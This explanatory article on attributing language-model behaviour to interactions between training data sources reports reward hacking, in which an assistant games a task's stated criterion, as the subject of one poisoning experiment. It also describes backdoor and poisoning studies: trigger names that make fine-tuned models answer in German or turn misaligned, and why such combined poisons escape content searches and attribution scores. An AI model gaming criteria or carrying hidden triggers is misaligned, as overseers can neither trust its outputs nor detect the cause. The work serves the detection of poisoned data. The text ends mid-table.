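# Attributing a model behaviour to interactions between training data sources

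## What it means for a behaviour to need several data sources

Training data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to the data it learned from. Most methods score each document or example separately by how much it raised or lowered the chance of a given answer. Some behaviours cannot be divided up this way because they appear only when a developer trains a model on two or more bodies of data together, and not on any one of them alone. An investigator tracing such a behaviour has to find the combination that produced it, and it is far from clear that the available methods can do that.

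A language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, until the predictions fit a body of text well. Developers train in stages. Pretraining uses most of the text, and fine-tuning then trains the resulting model further on a much smaller dataset, usually to teach it a skill or a way of answering. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, describes an openly released family of models pretrained on about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. Before fine-tuning, a second stage added 100 billion tokens with a good deal of mathematics and programming, and a third added 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, with many long documents.

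### Sources, scores and the outcome function

A *data source* is a body of training data that the investigator treats as one unit, such as a web crawl, a code collection or one fine-tuning dataset. A *behaviour score* is a number that measures how strongly a trained model shows a behaviour, for example the percentage of its replies that are in German. The behaviour can be undesirable, such as replying rudely.

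The *outcome function* v(S) is the behaviour score of a model trained on exactly the set of sources S. With two sources A and B, it has four values, v(none), v(A), v(B) and v(AB). In a fine-tuning study, v(none) is the score of the model before fine-tuning. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, based a method of valuing data on a function of this kind, and they allowed a "source" to be either a single example or a whole set. They also stress that the value assigned to data depends on the learning algorithm and the choice of score, so v describes one training recipe and one measurement.

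Two runs on the same data can also give different scores, because training uses random starting parameters and a random order of examples. This variation is called *seed noise*. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) recommends repeating each run and averaging the results, and v(S) is best read as such an average.

### Two sources, four training runs

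Suppose a manufacturer fine-tunes a chat model on two datasets, A and B, and then asks it questions like "Which town does the P-40 pump come from?" The behaviour score is the percentage of correct answers. The model scored 5% before fine-tuning, by guessing, and scores 80% after training on both datasets. Those two numbers leave open what each dataset contributed. Two more runs, one on A only and one on B only, complete the picture, and the picture could look quite different depending on what the datasets contain. (All the figures here are invented.)

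In one version, A lists the town each of the firm's pumps comes from, B lists the same for its valves, and the test has questions about both.

| Additive | Without B | With B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without A | 5 | 45 |
| With A | 40 | 80 |

Adding A raises the score by 35 points and adding B raises it by 40, whether or not the other is present, so the two contributions add up to the full 75-point rise.

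Now suppose dataset A records which plant builds each product, and dataset B records which town each plant is in. A model needs both to work out which town a product is built in.

| Complementary | Without B | With B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without A | 5 | 5 |
| With A | 5 | 80 |

Or suppose that both datasets list the home town of every product, in different words.

| Redundant | Without B | With B |
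| --- | --- | --- |
| Without A | 5 | 80 |
| With A | 80 | 80 |

The *interaction term* puts a number on the difference between these cases. It takes the joint effect of the two sources, v(AB) − v(none), and subtracts the effect of A by itself, v(A) − v(none), and the effect of B by itself, v(B) − v(none). What remains is

v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none).

For the additive table this gives 80 − 40 − 45 + 5 = 0. For the complementary table it gives 80 − 5 − 5 + 5 = 75, so the whole rise depends on having both sources. For the redundant table it gives 80 − 80 − 80 + 5 = −75, because adding the sources' separate effects counts the same 75 points twice. In general, *complementary sources* have a positive interaction term and *redundant sources* have a negative one. Most real pairs would fall between these extremes, but near-total complementarity does occur. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński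 and colleagues, 2026), a model fine-tuned on one dataset never replied in German to prompts containing a particular name, and adding a second dataset raised the rate to 72%.

Medical statisticians use the same formula for trials in which patients receive neither of two treatments, one of them, or both. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, warn that whether there is an interaction depends on the scale, since the absence of interaction on one scale implies interaction on another. If effects multiply instead of adding, the measure of interaction becomes v(AB) × v(none) divided by v(A) × v(B), and a value of 1 means no interaction. For the additive table, the value is 400/1,800, or about 0.22, which would count as a negative interaction. In the other two tables, the interaction has the same sign on both scales (the ratios are 16 and about 0.06), so the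 choice of scale matters mainly for moderate interactions. A score with a ceiling causes a related problem. Two sources that would each add 60 points to a percentage cannot add 120 together, so they will look partly redundant whatever they contain.

Interaction terms are also noisier than simple differences. If seed noise has a standard deviation of 3 points per run, the standard deviation is about 4 points for a difference between two single runs and 6 points for an interaction term, which combines four runs. Walter and Belo note that trials of this design often have too few patients to detect interactions, and an investigator with one run per cell has the same problem.

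An interaction can involve more than two sources. Suppose a third dataset, C, gives the region of each town, and the questions now ask for the region. The model needs all three datasets. Without C, the interaction term for A and B is zero, because neither helps, alone or together. With C, it is 75. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) shows that any outcome function can be broken down in exactly one way into a constant, a term for each source, a term for each pair, a term for each triple and so on. The *interaction degree* is the largest number of sources that share a non-zero term, which is three in this example. Three interchangeable sources also give degree three, so redundancy can complicate the function as much as complementarity does.

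### Removing one source, or training on one alone

The two simplest tests each make one comparison per source. *Leave-one-source-out retraining* trains again on everything except that source and measures the change in the behaviour score. *Source-alone training* trains on that source and nothing else. Applied to the three invented cases, in percentage points, they give:

| Case | Lost without A | Lost without B | Gained from A alone | Gained from B alone |
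| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | 35 | 40 | 35 | 40 |
| Complementary | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 |

Hammoudeh and Lowd distinguish between training data that is *necessary*, meaning performance falls without it even when plenty of other data remains, and data that is *sufficient*, meaning it can stand in for the whole training set. Each complementary source is necessary but not sufficient, so leave-one-source-out retraining detects it and source-alone training misses it. Each redundant source is sufficient but not necessary, so the results are reversed.

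With two sources, the gap between the tests is the interaction term. The loss from removing A is v(AB) − v(B), the gain from A alone is v(A) − v(none), and subtracting the gain from the loss gives the formula above. The two tests are therefore enough for two sources, but not for more. With ten sources, they use only 22 of the 1,024 possible sets of training data, and the gap for source A combines all of A's interactions with the other nine, so it does not show which sources A interacts with. The gap can even be zero if A is complementary to one source and equally redundant with another.

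A worse case needs only four sources. Suppose the manufacturer has two copies of the product-to-plant list, A and A′, in different wording, and two copies of the plant-to-town list, B and B′. Removing any one dataset leaves the score at 80, since the other copy remains. Training on any one dataset leaves it at 5. Both tests therefore assign zero effect to each dataset, although together the four account for the whole behaviour. Heidari and colleagues analyse this structure, in which a model needs at least one member from each of several groups of interchangeable sources. It is not unusual, because large training mixtures repeat a lot of material.

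### Whole sources and single examples

Researchers developed much of the attribution toolkit for single training examples. Whole sources behave differently, and there are far fewer of them. A well-funded investigator might test all 45 pairs of ten sources one by one, but a million examples make about 500 billion pairs.

Sources are also large. In the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supply 76.1% of the tokens, and scientific PDFs supply another 13.6%. Removing a single example normally has so small an effect that noise between retraining runs often hides it, as Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. Removing Common Crawl, three quarters of the text, would have an effect that is easier to measure but harder to interpret. The investigator would have to either shorten the training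 or repeat the remaining data more often, and either choice may shift the behaviour score for reasons unrelated to what the missing source contained. Methods that extrapolate from very small changes to the data are also less reliable for a removal this large.

The investigator also cannot measure a source's effect by adding up the scores for its examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that removing a coherent group of examples often has a larger effect than removing its members separately would suggest. This is redundancy again, but within one source. If one of a thousand similar documents is deleted, the model can still learn the same thing from the other 999.

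Examples from one source tend to share a format, a register and a population of authors as well as a subject, and any of these may affect the behaviour. Ghorbani and Zou found something similar when they valued medical records from 22 British health centres, treating each centre as one source. The Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. They suggested that this was because older patients were more likely to be diagnosed in the data as a whole, whereas age made no significant difference in the Nottingham records. This could happen even if every Nottingham record was correct. In a language model, one source might supply facts while another supplies the question-and-answer format that gets the model to use them, and a search for related content would not connect the two.

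The source is also the unit of training data that outsiders can most easily name. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the mandatory template for this summary has a section on data sources, including public datasets, private datasets, scraped data, user data and synthetic data.

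### The methods and the two questions to ask of them

Four families of methods could help find combinations of sources. Retraining with one source or a pair of sources left out measures values of v directly. The *Shapley value*, from game theory, averages the change a source makes over all possible orders of adding the sources, and the *Shapley interaction index* does the same for the joint effect of a pair or larger set. A *datamodel* is a regression, fitted to many retraining runs, that predicts the behaviour score from the list of sources included. *Influence functions* avoid retraining by using gradients and curvature to estimate how a small change in an example's weight would alter the model's output. *Group influence* extends this estimate to removing or adding a whole set of examples.

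Several of these methods give each unit of data a single score, and a common shortcut is to select the few units with the highest scores. According to *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), this shortcut ignores interactions between examples and over-counts near-duplicates. Heidari and colleagues prove more generally that a forecast made by adding up fixed scores has no interaction terms, however sophisticated the scoring method.

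A fixed score can still be useful, so it helps to ask separately whether each method detects the combination, meaning that every source involved gets a score that stands out from the rest, and whether its output shows that the effect is joint. Suppose there are ten sources, and the behaviour score falls by 30 points without A and by 30 points without B. Leave-one-source-out retraining has detected both, but these results don't show whether the effect is joint. If A and B each contribute 30 points independently, removing both would lower the score by 60, and a developer who wants to get rid of their whole contribution has to drop both. If they contribute 30 points only as a pair, removing either one gets rid of the whole contribution, so the developer can keep the other.

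## Controlled experiments in which a combination of sources creates the behaviour

Clarke and colleagues' German-reply experiment, published in November 2026, is the clearest measured case of complementary sources so far. It builds on *subliminal learning*, in which a teacher model passes a trait to a student model through data with no visible connection to the trait.

The teacher and student were both Qwen3-8B, an open model with roughly 8 billion parameters. The experimenters told the teacher to answer only in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They discarded every reply that wasn't a plain list of integers, so the 5,000 examples contain no German. They call this dataset *poisoned*, and the name Michael is its *trigger*. The *clean* dataset contains up to 100,000 number lists the same model wrote without the German instruction, for users with other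 names or no name.

Clarke and colleagues then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B, the students, and asked them ordinary questions, such as "Tell me a short story", with and without the name Michael. Students trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. When 100,000 clean lists were added, students answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael and never if it didn't. They named the effect *homeopathic learning* because diluting the poisoned data strengthened its effect.

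Adding data also lengthens training, but the extra steps don't explain the rise, because students trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture took stayed at 0%. A shortage of poisoned lists doesn't explain it either. Training on twenty times as many, without clean lists, gave at most 4% German replies in any run, and these were about as common for names the student had never seen as for Michael.

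The clean-only figure, also 0%, comes from a separate series in which every training set had 30,000 lists and only the poisoned share varied. A single run on a million clean lists also gave 0%, so 100,000 clean lists would very likely have given the same result. If the untrained model also scores 0%, as expected for English questions, the interaction term is 72 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 72 points, which is the whole effect. Training on each source alone would attribute none of the effect to either dataset, while retraining with one source left out at a time would attribute the full 72 points to each.

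### Other traits

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in several other settings. The figures are the percentage of test cases that show the behaviour when the trigger is present.

| Behaviour | Poisoned data only | Poisoned and clean data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German replies, Qwen3-8B | 0 | 72.0 |
| German replies, Gemma-3-4b-it | 0 | 98.7 |
| 19th-century persona, Qwen3-8B | 8.1 | 71.9 |
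| Misaligned replies, Qwen3-8B | 6.7 | 15.7 |
| Digits misread as 7, small image classifier | 9.8 | 60.5 |

The German result might have been specific to subliminal learning, which needs a teacher and a student that start from the same model. The persona experiment has no teacher. Its training data contains 600 poisoned examples, in which Michael is given archaic bird names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838), and 20,000 clean examples, in which James or Alice is given names from the same book that are still in use. Models trained on both often replied to Michael like someone from the 19th century, even on subjects such as immigration or energy. The 71.9% figure probably overstates how often this happened. It relies on a language model's judgements, and when a human rater checked 220 replies from Gemma models that the judge had marked as 19th-century, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona.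 Many of the rest had stray archaic fragments, which also appeared only in replies to Michael.

The misalignment experiment used examples of *reward hacking*, in which an assistant games the stated criterion of a task instead of doing the task well. Each poisoned example had a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that asked for reward hacking, a technique meant to stop the behaviour from spreading to ordinary use. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under a normal assistant prompt. A student trained on 970 poisoned examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the special prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. With 194 poisoned and 776 clean examples, the rate was 15.7%. Clean examples alone gave 5.4%, so the interaction term is about 8 percentage points. This figure is rough because the poison-only set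 had five times as many poisoned examples as the mixture.

In the image experiment, a small network learned from pictures of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. It was then tested on whether it would also misread patched pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. It misread 9.8% of them after training on 500 poisoned pictures, and 60.5% when the training set also included 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch. When the 9,000 added pictures were correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead, it misread 6.2%.

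The measured contribution of the clean pictures depends heavily on the choice of behaviour score. If the test uses patched 0s to 4s, the same networks almost always answer 7, whether or not they were trained on the clean pictures, so the clean pictures appear to contribute nothing. The interaction between poisoned and clean pictures also depends on a third group of data. Every training set contained 2,000 correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, and without them the poison-only network called most digits 7 whether they had a patch or not. The interaction degree is therefore at least three.

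### Which clean data works, and how much

Clean data works best when it resembles the poisoned data in everything except the trigger and the trait. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German replies disappeared. When they replaced half, the rate of German replies was 28% or 10%, depending on who had written the answers, compared with 34% with number lists only. In the bird-name experiment, clean data with the modern names of the same species worked best (60% for Qwen3-8B, in training sets that were 4% poisoned), compared with 40% for names from Audubon's book that are still in use. General instructions had no effect. A close match mattered less in the reward-hacking experiment, where general instructions raised misalignment to 9.7%, compared with 15.7% for matched clean data, but maths word problems left it at 6.0%.

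The trigger is also necessary. When the experimenters removed the names from every example in nine versions of the German experiment, the rate fell to 0% in all nine, including some where it had been above 90%.

The behaviour is hard to trace by content because the dataset that activates it contains neither the trait nor the trigger. A search for German text, or for Michael, would miss that dataset.

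The German rate also depends on the amounts of poisoned and clean data. In the series of 30,000-list training sets, it rose from 0% with no poison to 58.7% at 30% poison, and fell back to 0% when all the lists were poisoned. A second, independent set of runs gave 36.7% at 30% poison and peaked at 35% poison, so neither the height nor the position of the peak is certain. The behaviour also requires a minimum number of poisoned lists. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B did not learn it from 400 poisoned ones and began to answer in German at about 500.

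Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, did learn from poisoned data alone when given enough of it. It reached between 54% and 84% with 100,000 poisoned lists and 100% with 200,000. The same two kinds of data can be complementary at one size but not at another, and an outcome function that records only whether a source is included cannot capture this difference.

### The ridge-regression account

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Suppose the poisoned responses differ from what the original model would have written by an amount θ. The regression can credit part of this difference, t, to the task (continuing number lists) and part, g, to the trigger. It chooses t and g to minimise

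n_p·(θ − t − g)² + (a + q·n_c)·t² + c·g².

The first term is the error on the n_p poisoned examples, all of which contain both the task and the trigger. The second is the loss from crediting the task. The penalty contributes a to this loss, and each of the n_c clean examples contributes q, because a clean example has the task without the trait, which is evidence against the task as the cause. The value of q ranges from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. The last term is the loss from crediting the trigger, which comes only from the penalty.

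The key assumption is that a is much smaller than c. A network represents a whole task more strongly than a single name, so a smaller adjustment is enough to attach the trait to the task.

At the minimum, θ splits into three parts in the proportions 1/n_p (left unexplained), 1/(a + q·n_c) (credited to the task) and 1/c (credited to the trigger). The trigger's share is

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

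Only this share can show up in conversation, because an ordinary chat contains no number lists. Take the paper's illustrative constants, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1. Without clean data, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03, and the task gets 96% of the credit. With 100,000 clean examples, the 30 shrinks to 0.015 and L rises to about 0.76. (That this is close to the measured 72% means nothing. The constants are not fitted to the data, and the account assumes only that the German rate goes up with L.)

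The formula reproduces much of what the experiments found. Unrelated clean data leaves L at 0.03, and L stays low when there is too little poisoned data, however much clean data there is. When the total amount of data is fixed, L peaks at a poisoned share of √q/(1 + √q), which never exceeds one half. A peak at 30% or 35% would imply a q of only 0.2 to 0.3, which seems low for clean lists so similar to the poisoned ones.

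Measurements inside two students also fit the account. The experimenters measured how far each student's internal activity on chat prompts had shifted from the original model's, in the direction produced by an instruction to answer in German. That instruction causes a shift of 736 units. A student trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists had shifted 100 units for Michael and 51 for other names, although it answered in German for none of them. A student trained on the mixture had shifted 600 units for Michael. So the poisoned data has some effect by itself, but too small to change the language of a reply. A finer score, such as the probability of a German first word, might detect this effect, and the interaction would then look less absolute.

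Several results remain unexplained. In the regression, poison alone never gets L above about 0.03, yet Gemma learned from poison alone. More data of both kinds should always raise L, but in an experiment with a misaligned teacher, the rate was 70% with 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples and only 26% with 150,000 of each. The account also leaves out the training algorithm, yet Gemma students trained with plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive method never answered in German. Batch size also mattered, as students seemed to need about one poisoned example per batch. With only 500 poisoned lists in total, adding clean data eventually lowered the rate.

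Another possible explanation for part of the effect is that clean data simply adds more data. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that constraining how far a model can move from its starting point strengthens the transfer of hidden traits. More data also strengthened it, and they regard extra data as an implicit constraint of the same kind. But the amount of data can't fully explain the German experiment, where the same quantity of general instructions had no effect.

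Homeopathic learning may depend on how the model is fine-tuned. Feng and colleagues report that subliminal learning is typically absent under full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's parameters, but can be strong under LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small add-on. Clarke and colleagues used LoRA for all their language-model experiments except one check. In that check, all nine fully fine-tuned Gemma students learned to answer Michael in German, but six later lost the behaviour completely. The language models were small, the experimenters constructed the poisoned data, and nobody has tested the effect in pretraining or in full fine-tuning of larger models.

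### Studies in which clean data weakens the effect or changes nothing

Earlier work mostly found that clean data either has no effect on a poison or weakens it. Clarke and colleagues cite a subliminal-learning study by Schrodi and colleagues (2025) in which the biased data taught the trait by itself, and taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated the transfer. The ridge account predicts this if the biased data has no trigger, because the model can then attribute the trait only to the task, and clean examples increase the training loss from doing so.

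The largest study of the question is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025). They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents in which a trigger phrase is followed by gibberish. About 250 such documents taught every model to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

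This result doesn't necessarily contradict homeopathic learning, because the fine-tuning sets contained a contrast from the start. For every poisoned example, Souly and colleagues included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. They varied the amount of harmless instruction data, which also had no effect in the German experiment. No run tested the poisoned examples without the refusals, so we can't tell whether the two are complementary. Timing may also matter, since the effect slowly faded when they continued pretraining on clean text after the poisoning.

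Some poisoned data creates a behaviour on its own. When Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, between 19% and 25% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When they added general instruction data and put a trigger in only the poisoned examples, the misalignment appeared only on prompts with the trigger. They found no homeopathic learning with this dataset. In cases like this, the clean data determines where the behaviour appears but does not create it.

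### Facts in separate documents

In the example of the invented pump maker, one dataset listed which plant makes each product and another listed where each plant is. Several experiments have tested whether models can combine facts in this way, but few trained models on each source alone.

In an early example, *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place identified only by a code, such as City 50337. When asked which city the code stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time. A single distance fits any place on a circle around the known city, so the model must have drawn on several documents. But the baseline was the model's answers to shuffled prompts, and the main results include no model trained on a single distance or on a subset of the distances. An investigator would probably also count all the distances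 as one source, made up of documents that complement one another.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models could recall each fact and could usually combine them if they wrote out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Llama 3 8B Instruct did beat chance when both facts appeared in the same training document. It also reached about 20% accuracy when one fact was real and familiar from pretraining and the other was invented.

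For the pump maker, the 80% score with both datasets would probably require a test that lets the model reason in writing. If the test demanded an immediate answer, v(AB) might be no higher than v(A) or v(B), and the interaction would vanish even though the model had learned every fact. Putting each product and its plant's location in the same document might restore the interaction without changing the facts in the training data. The models date from 2024, and Balesni and colleagues note that the gap between written reasoning and immediate answers may narrow as models grow. They tested recall of each fact but did not train on either set of facts alone. That control is almost unnecessary here, because nobody can work out an invented birthplace from an invented marriage.

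Other experiments combine descriptions of a behaviour with examples of it. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) first fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of a fictitious chatbot that uses words beginning with vowels. They then trained it in rounds on replies with more and more such words. After four rounds, about half the words in its replies began with a vowel. A copy trained without the descriptions took seven rounds to reach that level. They also measured the model trained on the descriptions alone, so their design covers all four combinations. Adding the descriptions made GPT-4o learn the behaviour faster, though the examples alone were enough to produce it. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference.

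*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) has a cleaner result. One dataset linked two behaviours in a model without making it show either, and a second trained just one of the two directly. With neither dataset, both behaviours were at 0%. The linking data alone left both at or near zero, and the second dataset alone raised only the behaviour it targeted. With both datasets, the other behaviour rose as well, in all three pairs of behaviours tested. These results give all four values of v, and the untargeted behaviour is a clear case of complementary sources. However, the error bars reflect repeated sampling of replies, so they don't capture seed noise.

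Such results also depend on what each source contains. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) trained models on documents about a charter of good conduct before fine-tuning them on demonstrations, but many of the documents also included demonstrations. For two clauses that the fine-tuning did not cover, the experimenters replaced those documents with an equal amount of pure description, and the benefit of the document stage shrank in both models tested. Labelling the two sources "descriptions" and "demonstrations" would therefore have credited the descriptions with an effect that came partly from the demonstrations in the documents.

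### Attribution methods on these datasets

Clarke and colleagues did not apply an attribution method to any of their mixtures. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using number lists from teacher models that had a favourite animal. They scored every list with three gradient-based methods, including EK-FAC, an approximation to influence functions. They then trained one student on the highest-scoring tenth of the lists and another on the lowest-scoring tenth. If the scores are right, the first student should pick up the preference much more strongly.

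The EK-FAC scores sorted the lists well for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a preference for dogs, but less well with a preference for elephants. With Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, no method separated the lists reliably for any animal except dogs. Scoring individual tokens gave more consistent results. All the lists in a training set came from the biased teacher and none from a clean source, so the experiment shows only how well the methods rank examples within one source.

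Two further studies concern *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave more widely. *Concept Influence* (2026) ranks individual examples by their influence and checks the ranking by retraining. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) concludes that attribution can find the most harmful examples, and that these differ between models. Both studies look for the worst examples one at a time, which would not test whether a method can find a harmless-looking dataset that another dataset needs in order to produce the behaviour.

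The ridge formula gives some idea of what would happen if someone tried. Suppose a method could measure perfectly how much L changes when one example's weight changes slightly. In the mixture of 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, with the same constants as before, a poisoned example would score 400 times as high as a clean one. The clean examples' scores would add up to 0.009, although removing all the clean examples would lower L by 0.73. The poisoned examples' scores would add up to 0.17, although removing all of them would lower L by 0.76. Even with perfect scores, then, the investigator would find the poisoned examples but almost certainly overlook the clean ones, because each clean example is redundant with the other 99,999.

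## What mathematical analysis says the attribution scores can detect

An influence function would miss the clean examples in that calculation because it measures only the effect of a tiny change to the complete training set. Other scores average a source's effect over many training sets, large and small, so they are more likely to include one where the source matters. Mathematical analysis can show what an investigator could detect with such a score if it were measured perfectly, and more computing power can't fix any failures that remain.

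### Shapley values

Imagine adding the sources to the training set one at a time in a random order, and retraining the model after each addition. The Shapley value of source A is the average change in the behaviour score when A joins. As a formula,

φ(A) = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ A) − v(S)],

where n is the number of sources, the sum runs over every set S of sources other than A, and s is the number of sources in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which the members of S come before A and all the others come after it.

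With two sources, A is added first in half the orders and second in the other half, so its Shapley value is the average of the gain from adding A alone and the loss from removing A from the pair. The table applies this to three pairs of sources. Each pair raises the score by 72 points in total, the same rise as in the German-reply experiment.

| Pair | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B | Interaction term |
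| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complementary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 36 | 36 | 72 |
| Redundant | 0 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 36 | 36 | −72 |
| Additive | 0 | 36 | 36 | 72 | 36 | 36 | 0 |

Averaging the gain and the loss hides the difference between them, which is the interaction term. A developer who knows only that each source has a value of 36 can't tell whether dropping A would lower the score by 72 points, by 36, or not at all.

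This follows from two of the properties that make the Shapley value attractive. Interchangeable sources must get equal values, and the values must add up to the total effect, so each source gets half of 72 whatever v(A) and v(B) are. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) lists these among four properties that only the Shapley value has together.

The Shapley calculation discards more information when a mixture has more sources. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that Shapley values alone can't show which of two training sets would give the higher score. For any list of values, some outcome function with those values gives the first set the higher score, and another gives it to the second. The paper extends the argument to leave-one-out scores and to the *Banzhaf value*, which averages a unit's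 effect over all sets of the other units, weighting each set equally. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much information is lost. For ten sources, the Shapley calculation reduces 1,024 values of v to ten numbers, and v can vary in 1,013 independent directions without changing those ten.

The Shapley value is better than the two simple tests at detecting that a source matters at all. If adding a source never lowers the score, and raises it when added to at least one combination of the others, its Shapley value is positive. The pump maker's four datasets include two copies of the product-to-plant list (A and A′) and two of the plant-to-town list (B and B′). Both simple tests gave every dataset zero, but the Shapley value gives each one 18.75 of the 75 points.

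The attribution scores can still miss a source that makes a behaviour more frequent in one combination and less frequent in another. Suppose B alone produces a behaviour 60% of the time, A produces it 60% of the time only if C is present, and C suppresses B's effect unless A is also present. Then v(B), v(AB), v(AC) and v(ABC) are all 60, and the other values are zero. Adding C to A raises the rate by 60 points and adding C to B lowers it by 60, so C's Shapley value is zero. Its leave-one-out and source-alone effects are also zero. A clean dataset could plausibly act like C, since clean data strengthened a hidden trait in Clarke and colleagues' experiments and weakened one in Schrodi and colleagues' study.

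### Interaction indices

An interaction index scores pairs of sources as well as single ones. Let Δ(T) be the interaction term for A and B when the training set already contains a set T of other sources:

Δ(T) = v(T ∪ AB) − v(T ∪ A) − v(T ∪ B) + v(T).

The Shapley interaction index and the *Shapley–Taylor index*, which Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed as an alternative, both combine Δ(T) over every possible T. With t for the number of sources in T, they are

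Shapley interaction index = Σ [t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)!] × Δ(T)

Shapley–Taylor index = Σ [2 × t!(n − t − 1)!/n!] × Δ(T).

With only two sources, T is always empty and both indices equal the ordinary interaction term. This term is 72 for the complementary pair, −72 for the redundant pair and 0 for the additive pair, so the indices distinguish the three cases, which Shapley values do not.

They also recover the structure of the pump maker's four datasets.

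| Pair of datasets | Shapley interaction index | Shapley–Taylor index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One product-to-plant list and one plant-to-town list | 25 | 37.5 |
| Two copies of the same list | −50 | −37.5 |

The signs show which datasets complement each other and which can replace each other. The sizes differ because the two indices divide up joint effects differently. Breaking v(S) down into terms for single sources, pairs, triples and so on makes this easier to see. In the version that Dhamdhere and colleagues use, the term for A is the gain from A alone, the term for A and B is their interaction term, and the term for each larger group is what remains of its joint effect after subtracting the terms for its smaller subsets.

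The Shapley value splits every term equally among its sources. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each source only its source-alone effect and splits each larger term equally among the pairs inside it, so all its scores add up to the total effect. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair inside a term of t sources 1/(t − 1) of that term, and for three or more sources these shares add up to more than the term. *Faith-Shap* (2022), which compares several such indices, calls this failure to add up a critical caveat.

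Suppose answering a question about a pump's region requires all three of the maker's datasets, and having all three raises the score by 75 points. The Shapley–Taylor index assigns 25 points to each of the three pairs. The Shapley interaction index assigns 37.5 to each, or 112.5 in total. An investigator would have to assign each dataset an individual effect of −12.5 to bring the total to 75, even though no dataset lowers the score.

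The Shapley interaction index can also be zero for sources that clearly interact. Suppose any two of three sources are enough to produce a behaviour. Each pair is then complementary when the third source is absent and redundant when it is present, and the two effects cancel in the index. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair a third of the total effect, because it puts more weight on small training sets. You can't tell from either index that the interaction changes sign, so with few sources it makes sense to look at each Δ(T) before averaging.

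### The best additive approximation

A *linear datamodel* predicts the behaviour score by adding up one fixed number for each training unit included. To fit one, an investigator trains models on many random subsets of the data, each time including every unit independently with probability p. The fitted model is

v(S) ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, summed over the units i in S,

with the numbers θ that make the average squared error as small as possible. *Datamodels* (2022) applied the method to networks trained on small photographs, with one coefficient for each training image.

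Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, work out what the coefficients and the error mean. For any p, the coefficient of a unit equals its average leave-one-out effect, that is, the difference between having it and not having it, averaged over random sets of the other units. (Investigators often add a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero. This could erase a source that matters only when several redundant copies are missing.)

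To find the error of the best additive fit, Saunshi and colleagues again write v as a sum of terms for single units, pairs, triples and so on, but they measure each unit's presence relative to its average. This makes the terms uncorrelated across random training sets, so the variance of the score is the sum of the variances of the terms. The best additive fit captures all the single-unit terms and none of the terms for pairs or larger groups, so its average squared error is exactly the sum of the variances of those remaining terms.

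Here is what happens to the complementary and redundant pairs when p is 1/2.

| Training set | Complementary, actual | Complementary, fitted | Redundant, actual | Redundant, fitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither source | 0 | −18 | 0 | 18 |
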